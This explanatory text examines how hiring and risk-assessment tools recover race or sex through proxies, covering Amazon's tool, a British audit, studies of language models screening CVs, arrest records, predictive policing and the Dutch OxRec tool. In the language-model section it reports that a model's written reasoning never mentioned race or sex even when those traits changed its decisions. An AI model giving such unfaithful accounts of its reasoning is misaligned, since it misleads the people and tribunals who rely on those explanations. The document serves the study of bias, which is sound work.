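Leaving race or sex out of a tool's inputs rarely removes its influence completely. Just as seasonal work can indicate that someone belongs to group B, a hobby or postcode can indicate sex or race, and the fitting procedure will use any input that helps to predict the label. Hiring is the easiest place to study this, because researchers can change one detail on a CV and leave the qualifications the same.

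### How a tool recovers a missing trait

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women of equal merit apply to a firm. Its recruiters hire 30% of the men and 15% of the women. A developer then trains a tool on these decisions but leaves out the applicants' sex. On their CVs, 40% of the women and none of the men mention a women's professional network. The recruiters ignored this detail, so they hired 15% of the women who mentioned the network and 15% of the women who did not.

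Of the 400 people with the phrase, the firm hired 60, so the tool gives them a score of 15%. Of the 1,600 people without it, the firm hired 300 men and 90 women, so they score 24.4%. Every man gets 24.4%. The women average

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 24.4% = 20.6%

Leaving out sex reduces the gap between men and women from 15 percentage points to 3.8. But if the firm interviews everyone who scores above 20%, it will interview all of the men and only 60% of the women. The phrase has a low score only because everyone who uses it is a woman, and the recruiters marked women down.

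Further proxies bring back more of the gap. Suppose there are several such phrases, each on 40% of the women's CVs, independently of the others, and on no man's. Let q be the share of women who use none of them. People with none of the phrases score 15% plus 15 points times the share of men among them, which is 1 / (1 + q). All of the men get this score, but only a share q of the women do, and the other women get 15%. The gap in points is therefore

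gap = 15 × (1 − q) / (1 + q)

| Phrases | Women who use none | Men's average score | Women's average score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 36% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 22% | 27.3% | 17.7% | 9.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 28.9% | 16.1% | 12.8 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 29.9% | 15.1% | 14.8 |

With ten phrases, the tool reproduces almost the whole gap, although the developer never recorded anyone's sex. Real phrases are rarely exclusive to one sex, so each reveals less about a person's sex, but a language model uses every word on the CV.

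Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that clues add up in the same way in CVs without names. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men and women of four ethnic groups. The models could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but needed more clues to identify sex. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.47 for guessing sex from languages alone, 0.77 once the researchers added activities, 0.86 once they added volunteering and 0.98 once they added hobbies.

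The researchers also had 18 models choose between the CVs or score them. CVs associated with Chinese men came top most often, and those associated with Indian and Malay applicants tended to come last. The gap between the top and bottom groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. The clues were deliberately stereotypical, so ordinary CVs probably reveal less. Some clues, such as a robotics club, might also indicate skill.

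### Why an input predicts

An input that correlates with sex or race can be a fault in the tool, depending on why it predicts the label.

The phrase in the example predicts hiring only because the recruiters were biased. A developer can discover part of this by comparing people of the same sex. Among the women, the phrase made no difference to who got hired, so it helps predict hiring only because it indicates sex. To find out why sex predicts hiring, the developer needs an outcome that the recruiters did not decide, such as later performance in the job. But, as with the bail data, the outcome is missing for some people, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

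Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants, so using age in American risk assessment tools raises Black defendants' average score. But if, among defendants of the same race, younger people also reoffend more often, age is a real predictor of reoffending and not just a proxy for race. Whether a court should accept its use is then a question of indirect discrimination.

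A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that doesn't reflect a reason for the outcome. If an office hired most of its staff through one agency that prints all its CVs in the same font, a tool trained on that office's hiring data would give the font a high score. This would disadvantage women if the agency represents few of them. Comparing women with other women would not reveal the problem, because the font predicts hiring for both sexes, but testing the tool on another office's applicants would, because the pattern disappears there. A pattern that fails elsewhere isn't necessarily spurious, since a real predictor can also work differently in a new place, so someone still has to ask whether the input could plausibly be a reason for the outcome.

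Many inputs combine legitimate information with information about race or sex, and people disagree about which are fair to use. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, treat education and experience as legitimate reasons for a gap between groups, and names and addresses as proxies. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice. Someone may have less experience because earlier employers discriminated against them, and an address may be relevant if the job involves emergency call-outs. Statistics can show whether an input predicts performance, but not whether it is fair for an employer to use it.

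Yu and colleagues built about 60,900 CVs that match American population statistics and had language and image models score them. In 49 of 80 tests on CVs that did not state sex or race, the trait still affected scores in a way that their analysis could not attribute to qualifications, names or addresses. They conclude that the models infer the trait. Some of this effect may come from particular first names, because the analysis grouped categories to make the estimates stable. In 6 of 120 tests, two effects in opposite directions cancelled out, so comparing average scores would not have revealed them.

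### Amazon's tool and the British audit

The best-known real case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) adds that the tool was trained on CVs from a ten-year period, mostly from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs, according to Reuters passages quoted by the blog Super Punch (2018).

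Amazon made the tool neutral to the terms it had identified, but could not rule out that the tool would sort people in other ways. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives this as the reason the company abandoned it by early 2017. Arab News (2018) reports that the tool was also returning results almost at random. The case is therefore good evidence that proxies remain after known terms are neutralised, but weaker evidence that Amazon would have dropped an accurate tool because of bias.

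If Amazon had hired women at the same rate as men, the word "women's" would not have helped to predict who got hired, however few women had applied. Either recruiters had chosen women at a lower rate, or the tool looked for CVs that resembled the mostly male collection it learned from. The published accounts do not show which.

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports the regulator's audits of developers and providers of hiring tools in the British market between August 2023 and May 2024. Many providers compared how often their tools selected people from different groups. A common minimum was the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The firm in the worked example would fail this test because it interviews women at 60% of the rate for men.

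Providers that did not compare outcomes usually removed personal characteristics and proxies from the inputs instead, but without a comparison they could not know whether they had removed enough. Several providers guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, and the ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Inaccurate guesses can still do harm, as in the worked example, where the phrase identifies only 40% of the women. One company let recruiters use such guesses to filter out candidates, which is a much cruder problem than a hidden proxy.

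The auditors made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them fully and the rest in part, and the ICO (2024) says it has confirmed that they carried out the agreed actions. The audit did not cover generative AI, so the evidence on language models comes from researchers.

### What tests of language models have found

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They added names to 554 CVs and selected the 10% that most resembled each job description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

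The White names in this test were also more common than the Black names, as they are in the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The 85.1% figure therefore does not measure a response to race alone. How common a name is has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, so its effect here looks like a spurious correlation. Real Black applicants could still lose out, because their names are rarer on average.

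Later tests with chatbot-style models often found no gap or a reversed one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would invite applicants to a phone interview, using about 24,000 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

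Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained models to avoid discrimination, and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the evidence for the early part of this trend comes from a single model. A reversed gap is also no legal defence, because a man or a white applicant can be a victim of discrimination too.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports tests of language models on hiring decisions. Short prompts with an instruction not to discriminate produced almost no gap by race or sex. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared when the prompts included details that a real employer would add, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps always favoured Black and female applicants. Even without names,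 the models favoured members of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over applicants with the same membership at Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a tribunal that read it to find out whether race had played a part would have been misled. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for a brief explanation did not reliably reduce disparities.

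The type of decision matters too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Removing the names would therefore leave much of the gap in place. These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, since a model could invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less.

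Equal treatment is also of limited value if the model is bad at choosing. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of applicants in which one had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant in 96% of pairs, but many other models did worse. When applicants were equally qualified, the models often failed to rate them as equal, and for some jobs, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black and female candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored CVs lower simply because they included a name, while others scored them higher.

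Neither side in a discrimination claim can prove much by citing a general study of language models. They need tests of the model the employer used, with the same prompt and realistic applications, on the same decision. These tests are needed even if a person checks the model's output. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports on a follow-up experiment in which 528 people mostly went along with the AI's biases unless these were obvious. American courts will soon have to weigh such evidence, because in June 2026 a federal judge ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims.

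### When leaving out sex does harm

In the hiring example, the tool harms women because it recovers their sex. A risk assessment tool can harm women because it doesn't. Suppose that, among defendants of the same age and record, 50% of men and 30% of women reoffend, and that 80% of the training data are men. Without an input for sex, the tool gives all of them the same score:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

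This is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. A court with a 40% threshold would flag all of these women, although fewer than 40% of them reoffend.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2016 study by Skeem and colleagues as evidence that risk scores can overpredict women's reoffending when they treat women like men. High COMPAS scores overpredicted women's reoffending in Broward County.

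The two examples need opposite remedies because the firm's labels are recruiters' decisions about equally good applicants, while the reoffending labels are what defendants did, or at least what police recorded. Women's lower reoffending rate may therefore be real. Adding sex to the tool would correct the score, but a man who stayed in jail when a woman with the same record was released might claim direct discrimination.

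The argument is much weaker for race. In the Broward data, adding race did not significantly improve the prediction of new arrests. Where it did make a difference, it would tend to raise the scores of groups with more recorded arrests, who have the most reason to doubt that the records are fair.

### Remedies

Dropping an input works well if the input gives information only about the trait. Without the phrase about the women's network, everyone in the hiring example scores 22.5% and the tool loses no information about merit. But free text contains too many proxies to list. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which words like "cared" and "volunteered" were more common in women's CVs, and "repaired" and "competed" were more common in men's. Dropping a real predictor such as age also makes the tool less accurate.

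For point sheets and other simple rules, the developer can include the trait in training and then give everyone the average number of points for it. Suppose recruiters hired 10% of women without a technical certificate and 20% of women with one, but 25% and 35% of men. Half of the men and 30% of the women have the certificate, and equal numbers of each sex apply. A tool trained without sex gives the certificate 13.1 points, which is too many, because applicants with the certificate are more likely to be men. If the developer includes sex, the tool gives 10 points for the certificate and 15 for being male. The developer then gives every applicant the average of 7.5 points for sex, instead of giving men 15.

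The certificate still adds the 10 points it should, and a phrase that only signals sex adds none. The gap between men's and women's average scores falls from 2.6 points to 2, and the remaining gap reflects who has the certificate. The finished tool does not need anyone's sex as an input, though the developer needs it in the training data. The method assumes that being a woman lowered every female applicant's score by the same amount, and it cannot correct the scores if recruiters overvalued the certificate itself. Using it in the reoffending example would be a mistake, because averaging out sex would give women the same inflated score of 46%.

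A third option is to constrain the outcomes, for example by allowing only rules that select men and women at similar rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list constraints in training among the main strategies against bias. The developer doesn't have to find the proxies first, and where merit is equal, equal selection rates are the right target. Where the groups differ in real predictors, the constraint reduces accuracy, and the developer must choose which measure of fairness to equalise. A constraint on the overall gap can also be met when two effects cancel out, as Yu and colleagues found in some cases, but this doesn't help a woman who loses points for her address while other women gain points.

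Language models have no point sheet to adjust. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. They compared the average numbers for texts about Black and White people, and the difference gave them a direction, u, that corresponds to race. They then replaced each internal list of numbers, v, with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups, where the edit places every applicant. The researchers made the same edit for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5, and the method also worked when the only clue was a college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. This is the most promising remedy for language models so far, but an employer or court can use it only with access to the model's internals,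 which suppliers of commercial models usually withhold.

### Proxies in legal files

A court file contains more proxies than a CV, and a court can't simply delete most of them. It helps to ask what a postcode stands for. If people from an outlying estate miss hearings because the bus takes two hours, the court could record travel time instead, or hold the hearing by video. The same question arises for OxRec, which gives Dutch probation officers a risk score based partly on the defendant's neighbourhood.

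Employment may predict reoffending, but using it in a risk score can carry over discrimination by employers. Keita and colleagues cite an American field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively Black names reduced the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points. A defendant whom employers rejected because of his name could get a higher risk score for being unemployed. Even if the score were accurate, the judge would still have to decide whether it is fair to count his unemployment against him.

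Prior police contact is harder to test. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will have more recorded stops and more new arrests. Stops will appear to predict reoffending, even among people of the same race, because the patrols affect both the stops and the arrests used to measure reoffending. A conviction is better evidence than a stop because a court has examined the case.

Names are easy to remove before a language model summarises a file, and the summary usually loses nothing. But the file may still contain other clues to a person's ethnicity or religion, such as a mention of an interpreter, a place of birth or a mosque. A counterfactual test that changes only the name may therefore find no difference even though the model responds to these clues. The tester should change the clues together, except any that matter legally. In an asylum claim, for example, nationality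 and religion are often what the case is about, so the court cannot remove them.

Dialect is the hardest of these inputs to remove, because it is part of the evidence. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. A court could rewrite testimony in standard English before giving it to a model, but that can change its meaning. In African American English, "she been married", with the stress on "been", means that she married long ago and is still married. Someone who doesn't know the dialect might rewrite it as "she was married", which suggests that the marriage is over.

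## Do arrest records measure offending?

Adam Cole's tool predicts new arrests. Someone who reoffends is arrested for the offence only if the police find out about it, so a group's rate of new arrests depends on policing as well as behaviour. Police also arrest some people who have done nothing wrong.

Whether arrest records measure offending divides critics and defenders of risk scores more deeply than the choice between calibration and equal false positive rates. People can accept the same figures and still disagree about which of those two measures matters more. But both measures count people as reoffenders if they are arrested again and as non-reoffenders if they are not. If arrests are a distorted record of offending, neither side's figures show how well the tool predicts crime, and the gap in base rates may itself come from policing.

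### Equal behaviour, unequal records

Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police detect 60% of the reoffenders in group A and only 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a new arrest | 180 | 120 |
| Reoffend without an arrest | 120 | 180 |
| Recorded rate | 18% | 12% |

A tool that gives everyone in group A a score of 18% and everyone in group B a score of 12% is perfectly calibrated to the arrest records. But it rates A as 50% riskier than B when the two groups behave identically. A court with a threshold of 15% would flag all of A and none of B. Testing the tool on new cases would not expose the error, because the same police make the arrests in those cases.

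If r is the true rate of reoffending and d is the share of reoffenders whom police detect, then

recorded rate = r × d

Recorded rates of 18% and 12% would also arise if 36% of group A and 24% of group B reoffended and police detected half of the reoffenders in each group. In that case, the groups would really differ in how often they reoffend. Arrest records alone cannot show which explanation is right.

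In Broward County, the corrected base rates of recorded reoffending are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Both groups could have reoffended at the same rate and still produced these figures if police were about 1.4 times as likely to catch a Black reoffender as a white one.

Uneven policing also distorts the arrest records these tools use. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, recalls from her work as a public defender in New Orleans that three past arrests revealed little about a Black man, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, but were a much worse sign in a white man. A tool that ignores race gives both men the same points for those arrests. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its planned tool because their predictive value differed so much by race, even though this made the tool less accurate.

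### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police patrol those places. If officers then record offences there that they would have missed elsewhere, the next forecast points to the same places even more strongly.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use. Police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere in the city. Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's residents, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. If police had patrolled the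 areas it selected, Black people would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

At this stage the simulation contained no feedback. Lum and Isaac added it by assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted more and more strongly that crime was concentrated in those places.

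The police records and survey answers are real observations, the map of drug use is an estimate, and the patrols and the extra 20% are simulated. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime, precisely because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that the study used drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison, and that any unevenly recorded crime would cause the same problem. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) adds that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the company's predictions in emails to San Francisco's police.

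Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop mathematically. In a simple case, one officer covers two districts, Northside and Southside. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the district it represents and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

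Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of her visits to Northside and 11% of her visits to Southside. If she visits both equally often, Southside produces 52.4% of the new balls. Once Southside gets 52.4% of the visits, it produces 54.8% of the new balls, and its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to Southside. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the outcome depends on chance and on the old records. Starting with 60 balls for Southside and 40 for Northside, the long-run share of patrols in Southside is a random draw that averages 60%, so the officer never learns that the districts are alike.

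The remedy is to discard more of the crime records from the areas police patrol most. If Southside gets 90% of the patrols, the department discards the records of 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in Northside. The share of days that can add a record is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% for Southside and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% for Northside, so any remaining difference in the records reflects a difference in crime. This works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. In the model, crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it.

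Unlike the evidence above, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports an experiment with actual patrols, in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received either an algorithm's or a human analyst's map of 20 small areas to patrol, with the choice made at random. Arrests inside the mapped areas were about twice as common on the algorithm's days, but so was crime. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day.

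The Los Angeles experiment is a weak test of the loop that Lum and Isaac described, because its algorithm used burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. It was also poorly suited to detecting a loop that builds up over months, because treatment and control days alternated in the same divisions and presumably fed the same crime records. The Markup (2021) describes the researchers as PredPol's founders and takes their point to be that the software was no worse than human analysts. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

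Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* reports on predictions that PredPol made for police. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict crime there. Without an independent measure of crime, this disparity does not show that the predictions were wrong.

### What independent checks show

Defenders of risk scores can reply that courts don't have to predict "any arrest". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of outcomes such as missed hearings, which depend less on policing. Predicting reconviction is a smaller improvement than it seems, because it excludes arrests that a court found unjustified but still misses offenders the police never caught. If courts convicted 80% of the people arrested in both groups in the example, the recorded rates would be 14.4% and 9.6%, and A would still look 50% riskier.

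Researchers can also check arrest records against surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered. The results depend heavily on the offence.

For drugs, the critics are largely right that arrest records don't measure offending. Mayson cites evidence that Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. Policing strategy can also change these records enormously. Isaac describes how New York's arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their priorities, with most arrests in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Public marijuana use is unlikely to have risen that much.

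For violence, the evidence on the direction of the bias favours the defenders. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that the racial mix of violent offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix of people arrested. They also examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 American states, each with one victim and one offender, and calculated how many led to an arrest.

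| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

If police had been more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, the right-hand column would be higher. For robbery and assault it is much lower, so arrests may understate violence by Black offenders relative to white ones. Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black, whereas in Nashville 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

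Despite these figures, violent arrests are not a good measure of violence. A tool trained on both cities would underestimate the risk from people in Memphis, where an assault is half as likely to lead to an arrest. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. The data also contain only crimes known to police, and victims reported only about two in five violent incidents in 2019. Trust in police affects reporting too. Isaac cites a study estimating that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

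Self-report surveys cover offences that no victim reports. Mayson cites a study of young people in three cities that found large racial differences in police contact even among those who reported similar offending. People may lie in these surveys, but they have less reason to lie to a researcher than to a police officer.

A court should therefore ask which offences count in the outcome a tool predicts. According to Mayson, most tools predict an arrest for any offence, so they mix serious violence with offences that police find mainly by looking for them. A separate score for violence avoids much of the bias that concerns critics, though it predicts a rarer outcome.

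### Mayson's argument about an unequal past

Mayson thinks the real difficulty is prediction itself, which the debate about algorithms misses. Anyone who predicts assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police have arrested Black people more often, an accurate prediction of arrests will be higher for Black people, whether a formula or a judge makes it. Removing inputs or equalising error rates makes the prediction less accurate, and judges' predictions reflect the same past less precisely.

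The right response depends on why the records are unequal. If policing has distorted them, Mayson would have courts predict a different outcome. If no reliable record of the relevant crime exists, she would not let courts detain anyone based on a prediction. If offending rates really differ, she attributes the difference to segregation and poverty, and would respond to risk with support instead of jail where possible.

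Her title is too sweeping as a general rule. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) show that biased decisions can produce a tool that favours the group those decisions were biased against. They call this bias reversal. Suppose police consider searching 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people. In each group, half look suspicious. Of those, 30% carry a weapon, compared with 10% of the rest. Police search all the Black people but only the white people who look suspicious.

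| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 1,000 | 500 |
| Weapons found | 200 | 150 |
| Weapons per person searched | 20% | 30% |
| Weapons found per person in the group | 20% | 15% |

A tool trained only on the people searched, with no input for how suspicious they looked, would rate white people as riskier. A tool that counted everyone without a recorded weapon as unarmed would rate Black people as riskier, although the true rate of carrying weapons is 20% in both groups. Rambachan and Roth illustrate their results with a simulation on New York's stop-and-frisk data. Arrest-based risk tools resemble the second tool because they count released people whom police did not catch as not having reoffended. Mayson's conclusion therefore holds for arrest-based tools because of how their labels treat missing information, but prediction from a biased past does not always repeat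 the bias.

Mayson expects that judges would often do worse than a tool. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, supports this. It found significant racial bias among bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia that accurate generalising about groups could not fully explain, so these judges were adding their own bias to whatever they took from the past. In Mayson's New Orleans example, however, a judge could do better than a tool, because a judge who knows how the local police behave can discount a trivial arrest, which a race-blind point sheet cannot do. Mayson would let more complex tools weigh arrests differently by race, which risks a claim of direct discrimination.

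### When the label is a judge's decision

A tool that predicts how a tribunal will decide learns from past judgments, so its label is a human decision, like the recruiters' choices in the hiring example. Suppose asylum applicants from two countries have equally strong claims, but judges have accepted 50% of the claims from one country and 35% from the other. A tool that reproduced these decisions would look perfectly accurate, because it could only be tested against the judges' own decisions.

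Such a tool can still improve on individual judges, as the model that imitated New York's bail judges did. If one judge accepts 20% of a certain kind of claim and another accepts 80%, a tool trained on equal numbers of their cases would predict a 50% chance of acceptance, regardless of which judge hears the claim. But averaging removes only the differences between judges, so if nearly all of them are too sceptical of applicants from one country, the tool will reproduce that bias.

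In bail cases, researchers could at least check a model's imitation of past decisions against records of missed hearings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure. Successful appeals reveal some mistakes, but if applicants without lawyers seldom appeal, wrongful refusals of their claims stay in the training data as correct answers.

### What data would settle it

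To find out how much arrests misstate reoffending, researchers would need to follow people after release, ask them in confidence what offences they had committed, and link the answers to their arrests and risk scores. They could then estimate the share of reoffenders whom police detect, by race and type of offence. Fogliato and colleagues mention one such study, of young offenders in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, but caution against applying its findings to older people or other places.

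The survey would have to ask how often people offended. If each offence has a 60% chance of leading to an arrest in one group and a 40% chance in another, someone who commits three offences has a 94% chance of at least one arrest in the first group and 78% in the second, assuming the chances are independent. Among frequent offenders, a large difference in policing therefore produces a smaller difference in the label. Local victim surveys could be a second check for robbery and assault, but they are less useful for burglary, where victims seldom see the offender.

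A department that uses predictive policing could send some patrols to randomly chosen places and record the crimes officers discover separately from those residents report. In the model by Ensign and colleagues, random patrols reveal the true crime rates because police no longer choose where to look based on past records.

A court could check the judgments used to train a tool by having several judges independently decide a sample of the old cases again without seeing the original results. Where the law allows, some judges could receive versions with the applicant's nationality changed but an equally strong claim. If the judges accepted equally strong claims at different rates depending on nationality, the court would know not to use the old decisions as correct answers. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the old decisions were unbiased, because judges who know they are in a study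 may decide more carefully than judges did in the original cases.

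## OxRec: foreign data and proxy inputs in Dutch probation advice

From 2018 until February 2026, Dutch probation staff used OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool). Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners, and its inputs included a defendant's neighbourhood and income. The tool therefore combined training data from the wrong country with possible proxies for ethnicity. The fullest account is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report that the Dutch Justice Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published in February 2026. The Inspectorate also found programming errors, which are separate from discrimination.

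### How probation staff used it

Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example whether treatment or a ban from certain places would reduce the risk of a new offence. A staff member looks into nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, finances and attitude, then answers OxRec's 13 questions. Staff did this more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software put the result into the report automatically, and the Inspectorate found OxRec scores in 97 published judgments.

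The questions cover sex, age, time in detention, violence in the current and earlier offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental health. OxRec then estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one and two years. For any new offence within two years, a chance of at least 30% counts as "medium" and at least 50% as "high".

Like Adam Cole's point sheet, OxRec adds up weights. Its developers found them with Cox regression, a method that predicts when something will happen as well as whether it will. In a model of this kind,

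chance of reoffending by time t = 1 − S(t)^exp(score)

where S(t) is the share of people with a score of zero who have not reoffended by then. Adding w to the score multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w. In OxRec's formula for violence, being a woman takes 1.364 off the score, which cuts the rate to about a quarter. Drug misuse adds 0.4117, which raises it by about half.

### Swedish weights, Dutch defendants

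Researchers at Oxford University fitted OxRec's weights to data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch staff applied them to prisoners, but also to convicted people outside prison and suspects who had not been convicted.

Eleven of the 13 inputs also had different definitions in the two countries. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, voluntary work and looking after one's children counted too, so a parent at home got the weight the developers had estimated for paid work.

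Before introducing OxRec, the probation service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The developers thought the changed definitions and differences between the two populations might have contributed to the fall. An AUC of 0.68 is in the middle of the range for American pretrial tools, so OxRec was not unusually bad at ranking people.

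The test also showed that OxRec greatly overestimated how often Dutch people reoffended. The developers recalibrated it by multiplying everyone's prediction by the same factor, but kept the Swedish weights. Suppose that half the people have a drug problem, and that such problems matter less for reoffending in the Netherlands than in Sweden.

| | Prediction with Swedish weights | After multiplying by 0.8 | True Dutch rate |
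|---|---|---|---|
| Drug problem | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| No drug problem | 30% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 45% | 36% | 36% |

After this recalibration, the average prediction is exactly right, but predictions are 8 percentage points too high for people with a drug problem and 8 points too low for everyone else. This kind of recalibration also cannot improve the AUC. Correcting the weights requires fitting the model again on Dutch data. The training data included no Dutch cases, although such cases were not scarce. The Inspectorate points out that the probation service could have had the model refitted at the time of the Dutch test, or later with the records it had collected since 2018.

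### Removing migration background

The original OxRec had an input for migration background. The probation service left it out because using it would have treated defendants differently because of their ethnicity, which Article 1 of the Dutch constitution forbids. Instead, the service gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. This part of the score is therefore the same for everyone.

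The Inspectorate objects that a fitting procedure sets all the weights together, each corrected for the others. If a developer drops one input, the best weights for the rest change. Suppose the recorded reoffending rate starts at 20%, and a migration background adds 10 percentage points and a poor neighbourhood adds 5. In poor neighbourhoods 60% of people have a migration background, compared with 20% elsewhere. If the developer drops migration background, the best weight for a poor neighbourhood rises from 5 points to 9.

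| | True average rate | Everyone gets 30.75% of the 10 points | Refitted without migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhood | 31% | 28.1% | 31% |
| Elsewhere | 22% | 23.1% | 22% |
| Effect of neighbourhood | 9 points | 5 points | 9 points |

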